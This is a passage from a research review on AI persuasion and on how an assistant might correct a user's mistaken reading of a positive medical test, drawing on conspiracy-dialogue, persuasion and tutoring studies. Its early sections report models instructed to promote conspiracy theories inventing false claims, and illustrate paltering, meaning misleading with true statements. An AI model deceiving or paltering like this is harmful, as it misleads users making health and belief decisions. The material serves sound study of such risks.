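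This participant ended with a much more accurate belief, but it is hard to see good judgement in how they got there. Changes in belief about other theories raise the same doubt. In the 2024 study, belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points after the dialogue. But when a model argued for a theory, belief in other theories rose. People may have become more or less inclined to believe in conspiracies depending on which side they had just heard, rather than more discerning.

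With both versions of GPT-4o that could invent evidence, participants also rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and they thought its arguments were stronger. This is unsurprising, since they already half believed the theory. Users' ratings of an assistant's replies could therefore reward misleading ones.

Scott Alexander's doubts about convincing arguments apply here, since the versions of GPT-4o without safeguards moved people about equally far in either direction on average. Very large changes were somewhat more informative. With these versions, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. If the model was equally likely to take either side, and the side against the theory was always right, then someone who had moved that far could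 be about 70% sure of having moved towards the truth, since 16 ÷ (16 + 7) ≈ 0.70. That level of confidence is a weak basis for a medical decision.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to mislead by about two thirds and left its power to correct roughly unchanged. The drop is large, but the comparison isn't randomised because each experiment recruited its own participants. The model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it once it began to list accurate facts. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the ordinary model's effect, even though few of its claims were false.

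Using true statements to mislead is called paltering. An assistant could palter to our user by writing, "The test catches 90% of people with this disease, and it flagged you, so it makes sense to take this seriously." This leaves out the 89 healthy people whom the test also flags. Checking the assistant's claims one by one would not reveal the omission, because each claim is true.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when instructed to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims in that condition were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. So a capable model can resist this kind of instruction, but being capable doesn't guarantee that it will.

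A correcting conversation reversed the damage, at least immediately. With the safeguards removed, it lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where people had started. The researchers had first told people that the AI might have used false information, and this warning, which users don't get when an assistant makes an honest mistake, could account for some of the drop.

### More claims than anyone can check

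The conspiracy experiments had no human persuaders, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with several groups of them. In this study by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, an AI or a human tried to move people towards one of ten positions on British policy in text conversations lasting about 14 minutes. On average, the AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters.

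These positions weren't true or false in the way a conspiracy theory is, so the results measure influence but not accuracy. They do help explain the AI's influence. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. It then did no better than the debaters, who by then had practiced against it and studied its replies.

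The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Both figures are correlational, and faster, longer replies also differ in other ways. People were very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

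This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which short replies did as well as long ones, but the two results may be compatible. The short replies still contained 17.7 claims per conversation, compared with 26.2 in the standard dialogue. In the policy experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and going from 37 claims to 12 lowered persuasion by 4.2 points. At that rate, going from 26.2 to 17.7 would lower it by about 1.5 points, far too little for the conspiracy experiment to detect. The two teams counted claims differently, so this is only a rough check.

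Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, and nobody can check claims that fast while also writing replies. The people in these conversations were relying on the AI's honesty, even if they felt they were weighing the evidence. The count of 1,000 people would be better for our user's epistemic autonomy than a dozen persuasive facts about side effects, error rates and treatment guidelines, because the user can check the count in a minute using only the numbers they supplied.

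When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2024 conspiracy study, the effect had not faded after two months. The results may differ because the follow-up periods differed, or because people keep hearing arguments about public policy from all sides but seldom hear more about conspiracy topics such as the moon landings.

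### The people who resisted

Averages can hide people for whom a reply did nothing or made things worse. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their reading of the transcripts from the 2024 study, especially those of people who weren't persuaded. Some of these people saw the chatbot as gullible, which the researchers call negative anthropomorphism. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others thought liberals program all chatbots, or were angry at having to argue with a machine.

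Wardle and colleagues conclude that experiments that only compare ratings before and after miss much of what happens. How people respond depends on what they think the AI is, and researchers who ignore this could attribute to the arguments an effect that came from trust. They also warn that the experience may have strengthened some people's beliefs.

Trust in AI seems to help the assistant change people's minds, but it can't explain most of the effect. Across the two 2024 experiments and the second one in *Just the Facts*, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with an effect about 2.1 points larger. But people with low trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group. Costello and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much.

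It is harder to tell whether some people's beliefs grew stronger. The article doesn't report how many people became more confident, and angry words in a transcript don't show that someone did. The average could fall by 10 or 15 points even if a minority became more confident. One way to look for such a minority is to compare how many people's ratings rose after the dialogue with how many rose after an unrelated conversation, since some ratings drift upwards by chance.

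People who resist persuasion may also leave early. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of people dropped out during the standard dialogue, compared with 0.8% of those who read a single message. Technical failures explain some of the dropouts. Counting everyone who left as unchanged still gave an effect of 12.5 points, so the dropouts can't have produced the result. But people may find a single message easier to tolerate than a long argument.

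Wardle and colleagues also object that a randomised trial can't control its treatment when a paragraph of instructions produces a different conversation for every person. Random assignment still gives a sound estimate of the instructions' average effect, but the critics are right that it can't identify which part of the conversation caused that effect. They noticed that in the 2024 study's "disputing" conversations, the chatbot often asked open questions, affirmed what people said and summarised it back to them, although its instructions didn't mention any of these techniques.

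In one of their examples of resistance, a participant told the chatbot that they were "not as quick to trust official government sources as being proof of transparency". The researchers present this as a response to the chatbot's apparent naivety, but it is also an argument. A government report is weak evidence against a theory that the government is hiding something, at least for anyone who takes the theory seriously. In Pollock's terms, the participant has offered an undercutting defeater for the chatbot's evidence. An assistant that receives this objection should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the government's word, or explain why the report is reliable anyway, because citing more official sources wouldn't answer the objection.

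## What happens when the assistant only asks questions?

An assistant that only asks questions supplies no evidence, so whatever changes the user's mind has to come from the user. This seems good for epistemic autonomy, and it spares the user more claims than anyone could check. But it only works if the user already has the missing information or can work it out. Our user can, because the first two steps of the argument contain every number needed for the right answer. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked probably doesn't know about the rod in the flag, and won't learn about it from questions alone.

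### Three kinds of question

A clarifying question asks what the user means:

> When you say "people like me", do you mean everyone your age, or people with your symptoms?

The assistant can't know the answer, and a higher starting rate among people with symptoms could make the conclusion true.

A request for support asks what justifies a step:

> How did you get from the test's 90% to your own 90%?

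The assistant would learn from the answer whether the user swapped two proportions or subtracted 9 from 100. The user might also realize, while trying to answer, that they can't.

A guiding question has an answer that the assistant already knows:

> Of the 990 healthy people in every 1,000, how many does the test flag?

An assistant that asks guiding questions has already worked out where the argument fails and wants the user to work it out too. If it has picked the wrong step, its questions will lead the user to a mistake. A needless clarifying question does less harm, because it wastes only a few seconds.

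Without guidance, models may not ask any of these questions well. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, had GPT-4o play both a teacher and a student who believed a fallacious argument. In 90% of the dialogues, the teacher relied on one strategy, suggesting that the student consider the broader context and balanced perspectives. In 60%, it repeated the student's words without adding anything, and in 53%, it never explicitly challenged the student.

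Their own tutor uses Toulmin's model to choose its next move. If the student gives no grounds for a claim, it asks for evidence. If the student gives grounds but doesn't connect them to the claim, it challenges the assumption. If the argument is complete but still flawed, the tutor stops asking questions and refutes it. Twenty people tried the tutor and rated it above ordinary models, but those ratings don't measure whether anyone's reasoning improved. The design is interesting mainly because its makers wanted Socratic questioning but didn't rely on questions alone.

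### A chatbot that questioned conspiracy beliefs

Street epistemology means discussing with people how they came to a belief and how reliable that process was, without debating the belief itself. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, built a GPT-4 chatbot called Chip to do this. Chip had instructions to ask one question at a time and never to praise or evaluate an answer. It asked people to clarify their belief, say where it came from, describe any reservations, and imagine how they would view evidence against it. Then it gently challenged their assumptions and summarized the conversation. The exchange typically took five minutes.

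In April 2024, the researchers asked 2,036 Americans to rate seven conspiracy theories from 0 (total disagreement) to 10 (full agreement). They randomly chose three quarters of them to reflect on one of these theories. If someone in this group agreed with at least one theory, the researchers picked the one that person had rated closest to 8. They then randomly assigned people to talk to Chip, write down their reservations about the theory, or write down their reasons for believing it. The remaining quarter wrote down their reservations about an ordinary statement about food that they agreed with, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Everyone then rated their theory or food statement again.

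Belief fell significantly in all four groups. The figures below come from the study's regression, with the survey's average age, sex, education and ethnicity filled in, so they are approximate:

| What people did | Fall in belief (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Talked to Chip about a conspiracy theory | 0.4 |
| Wrote reservations about a conspiracy theory | 0.7 |
| Wrote reasons for a conspiracy theory | 0.4 |
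| Wrote reservations about a food statement | 0.4 |

No two groups differed significantly (p-values from 0.074 to 0.915). Chip therefore had no detectable benefit over an empty text box. If anything, the text box for reservations worked better.

Even these small falls may overstate the effect, because no group went without reflection for comparison. The researchers chose beliefs that people had just rated highly, and high ratings tend to fall when people rate the same belief again. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 1.4 points out of 100 after people chatted about an unrelated topic. The same fall here would account for about a third of Chip's effect.

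The published transcripts suggest why Chip achieved so little. One participant thought that someone had murdered the financier Jeffrey Epstein to protect his associates. Chip asked how he would respond to evidence for the official account, and he replied that undeniable proof would make him admit that account was true. A well-informed friend would have brought up some evidence at that point, but Chip could only note his openness and ask whether he had any unsupported assumptions, and he said no.

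Belief didn't fall significantly in any group among the third of people most inclined to see conspiracies behind events, or among those who said it was "extremely important" that their view be accurate. In the Chip group, by the regression estimate, belief fell about 1.3 points less among people who said accuracy was extremely important than among those who said it was not at all important. That seems backwards, since people who care about accuracy should be the most willing to revise their views. Meyer and colleagues suspect that the question measured how sure people were that they were right instead.

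Evidence seems to work better with committed believers. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview still lowered their belief by 8 points on a 100-point scale when the model used facts and arguments.

### Why general doubt is not discernment

Belief in the food statements fell about as much as belief in the conspiracy theories. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection could weaken true beliefs as well as false ones, at least at first. The evidence is weak because the experiment used only three food statements, and their truth is debatable. But the conclusion is plausible, since asking people for their reservations encourages doubt whether or not the belief is true.

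Suppose someone is 80% sure of each of ten claims, and five of them are true. After some reflection they are 76% sure of each. They are now a little less overconfident, but they are still as sure of the false claims as of the true ones, so their discernment hasn't changed. If nine of the ten claims had been true, the same reflection would have made them less accurate, because 80% was already too low.

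The same thing could happen with the medical test. One user might believe their chance of illness is 90%, while another has counted correctly and believes it is 9%. An assistant that asks both of them "What reservations do you have about that figure?" will probably make both less sure, even though only one is wrong. If it instead asks how many healthy people the test flags, the first user has a chance to find the mistake and the second can confirm the answer.

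### Does explaining a belief expose a gap?

One reason to expect more from questions is the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday objects and natural events, and that their confidence drops when they find they can't. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who had to explain how a political policy would achieve its goal became more moderate about it. If that finding holds, an assistant could weaken a poorly supported opinion just by asking "How would that work?"

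In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three close, preregistered attempts to replicate the political result, and all three failed. People said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

A check in the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues gave a similar result. Most participants wrote out the evidence for their theory before rating it, but one group rated it first. Ratings averaged 80.5 among those who wrote first and 82.5 among those who rated first. The difference is small and could easily be due to chance.

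So people can discover that they don't understand something and still believe it. This can be reasonable, since someone who can't explain how a refrigerator works can still be right that it keeps milk cold. Our user might answer "How did you get from the test's 90% to your own 90%?" with "I'm not sure, now that you ask", and then stay near 90% because no other number has come up.

Asking the user to support a bad step also may not expose the error, because many bad steps are easy to explain. A user could defend step 4 by saying, "The test is wrong 9% of the time, so it's right 91% of the time." Because that explanation sounds sensible, giving it may make the user more confident in the step.

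### Questioning compared with arguing

The ideal experiment would randomly assign people either to a chatbot that only asks questions about their belief or to one that argues against it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment as of late 2026, although a few studies come close.

In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), students worked on essays with either a structured Socratic chatbot or a general tutoring chatbot. Neither tried to refute what the students believed. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) included a chatbot that always disagreed, and 59% of the people who talked to it changed their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that took their side. But the study had only 83 participants, none of its chatbots was limited to questions, and a changed opinion isn't necessarily more accurate.

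The only remaining comparisons are between separate experiments. Chip's effect of 0.4 on a 10-point scale is about 4 points out of 100. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points and the version without evidence lowered it by 3.8. Questioning therefore looks about as weak as arguing without evidence. I find that plausible, but the studies differ in ways that could make the similarity a coincidence.

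Meyer and colleagues gave people a list of theories and excluded anyone who disagreed with all of them, while Costello and colleagues had people describe a theory of their own in detail. A trial that tested both kinds of chatbot could easily contradict the comparison between these studies.

### Turning an explanation into a question

The result most favorable to asking questions comes from *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), in which 204 people judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation of what was right or wrong with the reasoning, and some got the same information as a question. People spotted flawed statements significantly more often with the questions than with the explanations or no help.

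Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives one of the items. It claimed that violent video games cause aggression, based on a case in which one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. The question version was whether one aggressive person who played a violent game means that everyone who plays must be aggressive.

This is a very direct guiding question. It identifies the faulty inference, from one player to all players, so the reader only has to answer "no". It is a locating reply phrased as a question. The experiment therefore supports phrasing a diagnosis as a question, but it doesn't show that people find faults when the assistant withholds the diagnosis, as Chip did.

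The reported gain is also in identifying flawed statements. People who became suspicious of everything would catch more of these too, so the gain shows better discernment only if they didn't also reject more valid statements. According to MIT Media Lab's project summary, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, questions also made people keener to check other sources. That is welcome, but it could reflect either better discernment or general suspicion.

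The experiment favored asking questions in two ways. The AI was always correct, so its questions never led anyone to look for a flaw that didn't exist. The arguments also weren't the participants' own, and Trouche and colleagues found that people are much better at rejecting a bad argument when they think it is someone else's. Nobody seems to have published a replication, either with other people's arguments or with participants' own.

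### When a question sounds like a correction

In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025) watched people respond to questions about their own work. Twenty mechanical designers used unfamiliar software to design a bracket for a ship's engine. The software generates the shape, but the designer has to specify which forces the bracket must bear and where to leave room for bolts.

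Five designers worked alone. The other fifteen used a voice agent that they believed was an AI, but a person was watching their screen and typing its messages. For five of them, the agent only asked questions, even when they asked it something. For another five, it helped with planning and sketching, made suggestions and answered factual questions. For the last five, experts from the software's maker helped however they liked, except by giving instructions.

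Each bracket earned one point for each of five requirements it met. The average score was 4.0 with questions only, 3.2 with planning help, 3.4 with the experts and 1.0 with no help. With five people in a group, the differences between the kinds of help mean very little. The gap between help and no help is hard to dismiss, though, because everyone who worked alone scored 1.

The agent asked 118 questions in all, and about a quarter visibly led the designer to consider something new. Questions worked especially well when they made people picture the real bracket. One designer had the forces backwards and corrected them after the agent asked which side of the bracket held the engine's weight. Another left more room around the bolts after the agent asked about servicing the part.

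The agent later asked the same designer who had corrected the forces, "What would happen if the load cases were set up incorrectly?" The load case, the description of the forces, was correct at that point, but the designer began to doubt it and changed it for the worse. Gmeiner and colleagues think that repeated questioning had led this person to rely on the agent instead of thinking the problem through.

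A second designer had applied a force to a part of the bracket that was also fixed in place, which cancels the force out. The agent made a plain request for support, asking what the designer intended. After this one question, the designer explained the intention, found the explanation convincing, and kept the mistake.

Telling people directly about an error didn't always get them to correct it either. Two designers who used the planning agent kept a faulty load case even though the agent repeatedly pointed out the problem and suggested how to fix it. They preferred their own intuition, which was partly wrong.

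It is tempting to blame the designer who abandoned the correct setting, but taking a question as a hint can be reasonable. Suppose one of the six steps in a user's argument is faulty. Suppose also that an assistant asks about 90% of faulty steps and 9% of sound ones. When it asks about a step, the chance that the step is faulty rises from one in six to two in three:

(1/6 × 0.90) ÷ (1/6 × 0.90 + 5/6 × 0.09) = 0.150 ÷ 0.225 ≈ 67%

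The assistant's question gives the user good grounds to suspect the step before they have thought about it. The designers seem to have noticed this, since they answered 11 of the 118 questions with remarks such as "Yeah, you are right", although the agent had asserted nothing.

An assistant can reduce the problem by saying why it is asking. "I haven't found anything wrong with this step, but how did you choose the threshold?" gives the user no reason to drop a sound step. If the assistant has found a fault, saying "I think there's a problem in step 4, and I'd like you to try the count yourself" is more honest than asking a leading question, which can be a covert form of persuasion.

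Refusing to answer also discourages users from asking. Two of the five designers with the questioning agent asked it something early on, got a question back, and stopped asking. A user who learns that an assistant never answers will take their questions elsewhere, including the ones that would have revealed the mistake.

### Questions that people can use

Experts may gain little from questions about things they already check. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (2026), Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues added questions to a program that predicts how well treatments for chronic back pain will work. One question was whether it mattered that the patient was 47, close to a warning threshold of 50. Another was whether the program's prediction had changed the clinician's initial judgement, and why.

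Six spine specialists said the questions wouldn't help them much to reflect on their decisions. They already routinely considered earlier operations, and they thought the patient's age was less important. They saw some use for the questions as reminders at the end of a long day, and for novices who might otherwise trust the program too readily. These are opinions from interviews, and nobody measured whether the questions improved decisions.

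Fischer and colleagues used the interviews to draw up five conditions for a useful question. It should fit the context, raise something outside the person's standard reasoning, be possible to answer and act on, come at the right time, and not demand too much. "How many of the healthy people test positive?" does well because our user has overlooked the healthy people, can get the answer from step 2, and can act on it by redoing step 4. "Have you considered other perspectives?" fits almost any argument and gives the user nothing to act on.

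Questions can also contain errors. Meyer and colleagues argue that made-up facts are not a significant concern with a chatbot like Chip, because it introduces no facts or statistics. But when Fischer and colleagues had a language model write questions about patients, a few mentioned measurements, such as hemoglobin levels, that were not in the data. If an assistant asked our user "How does your family history affect the one in 100?", the user might reasonably assume that it did and raise the figure without evidence.

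## What do tutoring studies show about pointing to an error?

A tutor checking a student's working has much the same choice as the assistant. The tutor can point to the line that went wrong, argue for a different answer, or ask a question and wait. The student worked alone, like our user, whereas most experiments on corrections had people judge someone else's argument. Tutoring studies also tend to end with a test that students take without help, which measures unassisted accuracy directly.

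Tutoring is an imperfect parallel to our case. A physics tutor knows the right answer, and so rarely sends a student to look for an error that isn't there. Students have also agreed to a lesson, expect correction, and seldom have a personal stake in the answer, whereas our user only wants to know whether to start treatment.

### Feedback on the answer or on the step

Kurt VanLehn, an American researcher on tutoring software, compares tutors by how much work a student does between one piece of feedback and the next. His slides for a talk (VanLehn, 2012) illustrate the main types. With answer-based tutoring, the student works on paper, enters a final answer and gets feedback on it. With step-based tutoring, the student enters each line, such as an equation, and gets feedback on each one. Substep-based tutoring adds questions about the reasoning behind a line. People commonly believed that more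 frequent interaction always made tutoring more effective, and that human tutors were the most effective.

VanLehn's 2011 review of the experiments contradicted this. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a page of lecture notes, gives his averages. Compared with no tutoring, answer-based tutoring raised scores by 0.31 standard deviations, step-based tutoring by 0.76 and human tutoring by 0.79. Step-based tutoring was therefore more than twice as effective as answer-based tutoring and almost as effective as human tutoring. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with step-based tutoring does better than about 78% of untutored students, compared with about 62% for answer-based tutoring.

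One plausible reason is that a student who hears only that the final answer is wrong has to search the whole chain for the mistake. Our user would have to search six steps after hearing "You shouldn't start treatment", but only one after hearing "step 4 doesn't follow". But step-based tutors also offer hints and catch early mistakes before they affect later lines, so we can't tell from the averages how much of the gain comes from locating the error.

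More than one set of averages supports the result for human tutors. In a comparison described in LearnLab's *Plateau study*, human tutors raised scores by 1.31 standard deviations over ordinary homework, and step-based software raised them by 1.01. The difference was not statistically reliable.

### Learning after getting stuck

In *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003) looked for the moments in tutoring sessions that led to learning. Two experienced tutors helped 42 students through five physics problems, talking by phone while watching the student's screen. Each session took three or four hours. Tests before and after showed which principles each student had learned.

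The researchers then examined what happened when a principle that the student had missed on the first test came up in the session. They were interested in impasses, moments when students get stuck, find out that they have made an error, or get something right but aren't sure of it. For four of the principles, the results were:

| What happened in the session | Students who then got it right on the final test |
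|---|---|
| The student reached an impasse | 33 of 62 |
| The tutor applied the principle | 3 of 14 |
| The student applied it correctly without any doubt | 2 of 19 |

The students in the last row got the problem right, but most of them were working on a problem whose wording gave the principle away, so they could succeed without understanding it. The table doesn't prove that impasses cause learning, because students weren't randomly assigned to reach an impasse, and they reached far more impasses on some principles than on others.

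VanLehn and colleagues don't count an error as an impasse if nobody detects it, so our user, who thinks the argument is finished, hasn't reached one. Telling the user that something is wrong with step 4 would create an impasse. A neutral question might not, since the conspiracy believers answered everything Chip asked and kept their beliefs.

What the tutors said after an impasse seemed to matter less than the researchers had expected. Most features of their explanations had no detectable link with learning, though a few did. Thirteen students wrote a wrong equation for the distance an object travels. Four of the six whose tutor explained why it was wrong went on to learn the right one, compared with one of the seven whose tutor didn't. With so few students, a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

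Derivations did not help students learn the distance equation. None of the eight students who saw the tutor derive it by algebra or calculus learned it, compared with seven of the 14 who didn't see a derivation. In another problem, about a descending elevator that is slowing down, no student ever stated the general rule that a slowing object accelerates against its direction of motion, but students were more likely to solve a later problem about a truck if the tutor had stated it.

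For the medical test example, these results favor a reply that explains why 90% is wrong without deriving Bayes' rule. The reply should also state the general point that the share of ill people who test positive differs from the share of people testing positive who are ill. Otherwise, the user may not recognize the same mistake with another disease and other figures. Because the samples are small, this is only a reasonable guess.

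VanLehn and colleagues suggest that tutors let the student reach an impasse, then prompt them to find the right step and explain it, and give an explanation only if the student tries and fails. They note that human tutors often skip the prompt.

### Socratic and didactic tutors

*A Comparative Evaluation of Socratic versus Didactic Tutoring* (Rosé, Moore and colleagues, 2001) compared questioning students first with explaining first. Twenty university students took a computer course in basic electricity while a tutor behind a partition watched their screens and typed to them. The tutor stepped in mostly when a student answered an important question wrongly or got stuck on a lab exercise. In the didactic condition, she explained the point and then asked questions about it. In the Socratic condition, she got the student to supply as much of the explanation as possible.

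Students commonly tried to measure a voltage across a closed switch, where there is none. The tutor told one student, who was taught didactically, that every point on a conductor is electrically the same, so the two leads must go on either side of something that creates or uses up voltage. Then she asked where that might be. She asked another student, who was taught Socratically, whether a switch is a source of electricity. The student said yes, because no energy flows when it is off. The tutor agreed that no energy flows then, and asked whether the switch causes the current or merely lets it through. After a few more questions, the student worked out where to put the leads.

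The Socratic group's average score rose by 17 points and the didactic group's by 11. The difference, one standard deviation, would be very large if it were reliable, but it was only a trend (p < 0.1). The Socratic group also happened to have much better SAT scores, averaging 1161 against 961. When the researchers adjusted for this, using the 17 students whose SAT scores they had, the difference was no longer close to significant (p > 0.20).

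Rosé and colleagues also point out that, for each of the course's 47 rules, more students improved in the Socratic group than in the didactic group, which they consider very unlikely to be chance. But the same 20 students produced all 47 results, so if the Socratic group happened to contain quicker learners, it would probably have done better on most rules anyway.

Even a clear result wouldn't have been evidence for using questions alone, because both groups got questions. The didactic conversations contained about 70% as many open-ended questions as the Socratic ones. The Socratic tutor also supplied information when she asked whether the switch causes the current or lets it through, since one of those options is the right answer.

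Chi (2001) allowed tutors to prompt students but not to explain anything, and the students learned as much as those with ordinary tutors. But the prompted students had a textbook passage in front of them, so they could look up what the tutor wasn't allowed to say, and their reading ability limited what they got from it. Someone talking to an AI assistant may not have such a text.

Asking people to explain their steps can also work if they get feedback on their explanations. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues describe an experiment with high-school geometry software in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*. One group solved problems in the usual way. The other also had to name the theorem behind each step and got feedback from the software on whether they were right. Both groups spent the same amount of time, so the explaining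 group practiced only half as many steps. They did as well as the other group on ordinary problems and better on problems that didn't contain enough information for an answer.

Recognizing that an answer doesn't follow from the given information is close to what our user failed to do in step 4. Students mostly ignored the request when a different version of the software asked them to type explanations in their own words and gave no feedback.

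### Correcting at once or waiting

A tutor who spots an error also has to decide when to mention it. Koedinger and colleagues summarize a 2005 experiment in which Santosh Mathan and Koedinger taught spreadsheet formulas to temporary office workers for nearly three hours. A typical task was to multiply several people's hours by one hourly wage. If the formula doesn't lock the wage cell with a dollar sign, it works in the first row but may show $6,000 instead of $300 when copied to the next.

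One version of the tutoring software stepped in as soon as someone typed a faulty formula. The other waited until they had copied the formula and the wrong figures had appeared, then guided them through what had gone wrong and how to fix it. People who used the second version scored 88% on an immediate test of similar problems, compared with 79% for those who used the first. A week later, on problems that required applying what they had learned in a new way, the second group scored 74% and the first scored 60%.

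Koedinger and colleagues doubt that waiting alone would have helped, because the delayed version also gave better support for reasoning about the error. They add that the method may fail where errors are harder to see. It is poorly suited to a medical decision, because a healthy user who takes the treatment will stay free of the disease and may credit the pills. They would see no obviously wrong result, like the $6,000, to alert them to the error.

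Waiting is also riskier when someone is about to act than in a practice exercise. Its benefit is that the person sees a visibly wrong result. An assistant can still provide that benefit before the user takes any pills, by asking what else would have to be true if step 4 were right.

### Questions that end in a contradiction

One tactic that VanLehn and colleagues recorded among physics tutors was to show a student that an answer contradicted something the student already knew. A student said that a descending elevator accelerates downwards as it slows. The tutor asked how downward acceleration would affect the elevator's velocity. It would increase the velocity, so the tutor then asked whether the elevator was speeding up. The student knew that it wasn't, and had to give up the first answer.

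In *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code*, Al-Hossami and Bunescu (2025) turned this tactic into a procedure for teaching programming. In their example, a student has to write a function that squares the average of two numbers. The student computes the average as `x + y / 2`, believing that the computer does the addition first. For 1 and 3, the function should return 4, but it returns 6.25.

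Before asking anything, the tutor writes out a line of reasoning that starts with the failed test and ends by contradicting the student's belief. It has two halves:

1. The first half works forwards from the belief. If addition came first, 1 + 3 / 2 would be 4 / 2, which is 2.
2. The second half works backwards from what the program did. It returned 6.25, which is the square of the computed average, so that average was 2.5.

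The same expression can't be both 2 and 2.5. The tutor then turns each inference into a question, so the student states the prediction before learning that it is false. The discomfort of the clash is meant to lead the student to find the false belief and replace it with one that lasts.

For our user, the belief to test is that 90% of the people the test flags are ill. The assistant could build the questions like this:

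| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Of 1,000 people like you, how many are ill, and how many of those does the test flag? | 10 are ill, and it flags 9 |
| If 90% of everyone it flags is ill, how many healthy people can it flag? | 1, because 9 out of 10 is 90% |
| How many of the 1,000 are healthy, and how many of those does the test flag? | 990, and it flags about 89 |

If the user's 90% were right, there would be only one false alarm, but the user's own figures give 89. The earlier questioning reply led straight to 9 in 98, which a user could dismiss as a trick. In this reply, the second question makes the user work out what the 90% implies, and the third shows that the 90% can't be right.

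Al-Hossami and Bunescu warn that a long line of questions can overload the student, and they shorten it by simplifying the problem. They would cut down a program that changes every letter of a word, for instance, to one that changes a single letter. The medical test has a simple version too:

> Suppose 1,000 people take this test and none of them is ill. It will still flag 90 of them. By the reasoning in step 4, how likely is each of those 90 to be ill?

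This takes almost no arithmetic, but like the basketball player, it only shows that the rule fails.

A contradiction also leaves open which belief to drop. The programming student can't dispute the 6.25, because the computer printed it, but our user could keep the 90%, give up step 1, and decide the disease must be more common than one in 100. The assistant can then show how common it would have to be. A positive test multiplies the odds of illness by ten, and a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, so the odds before the test would have to be 0.9 to 1. The user would have to believe that about 47% of people like them have the disease.

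Models seem able to plan such questions. Al-Hossami and Bunescu tried 14 model configurations on 227 faulty programs, and the best produced correct lines of reasoning up to 91% of the time and valid conversational turns up to 98.7% of the time. Another language model graded the results, and a model also wrote the student's replies. Real students may miss the contradiction or draw the wrong lesson from it.

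### Results with an AI tutor and without it

A reply can help someone with their current problem without teaching them anything. Our user's current problem is whether to start treatment, and the test of learning is whether they can interpret their next medical result correctly on their own. A large trial with high-school students shows how much the immediate benefit of help can differ from what people learn.

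Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes.

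*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that during practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than those with textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. After the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had one. GPT Tutor's safeguards removed most of this harm, but that is a modest result after such a large gain in practice. The practice scores alone would have made both tools look much better than they were.

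The trial doesn't establish that assistants should give hints and withhold the answer, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. The teachers' input may have made GPT Tutor more accurate as well as less likely to give answers, and the much higher practice scores of students who used it suggest that it did more than withhold answers.

The harm also came from how students used the chatbot. Bastani and colleagues found that those with GPT Base used it as a crutch. Our user has already worked through six steps and asked for a check, so pointing out the fault in step 4 is closer to a tutor's response to a mistake than to supplying a solution on request. If the user had just pasted in the test result and asked "Am I ill?", the case would be much more like that of the students with GPT Base.

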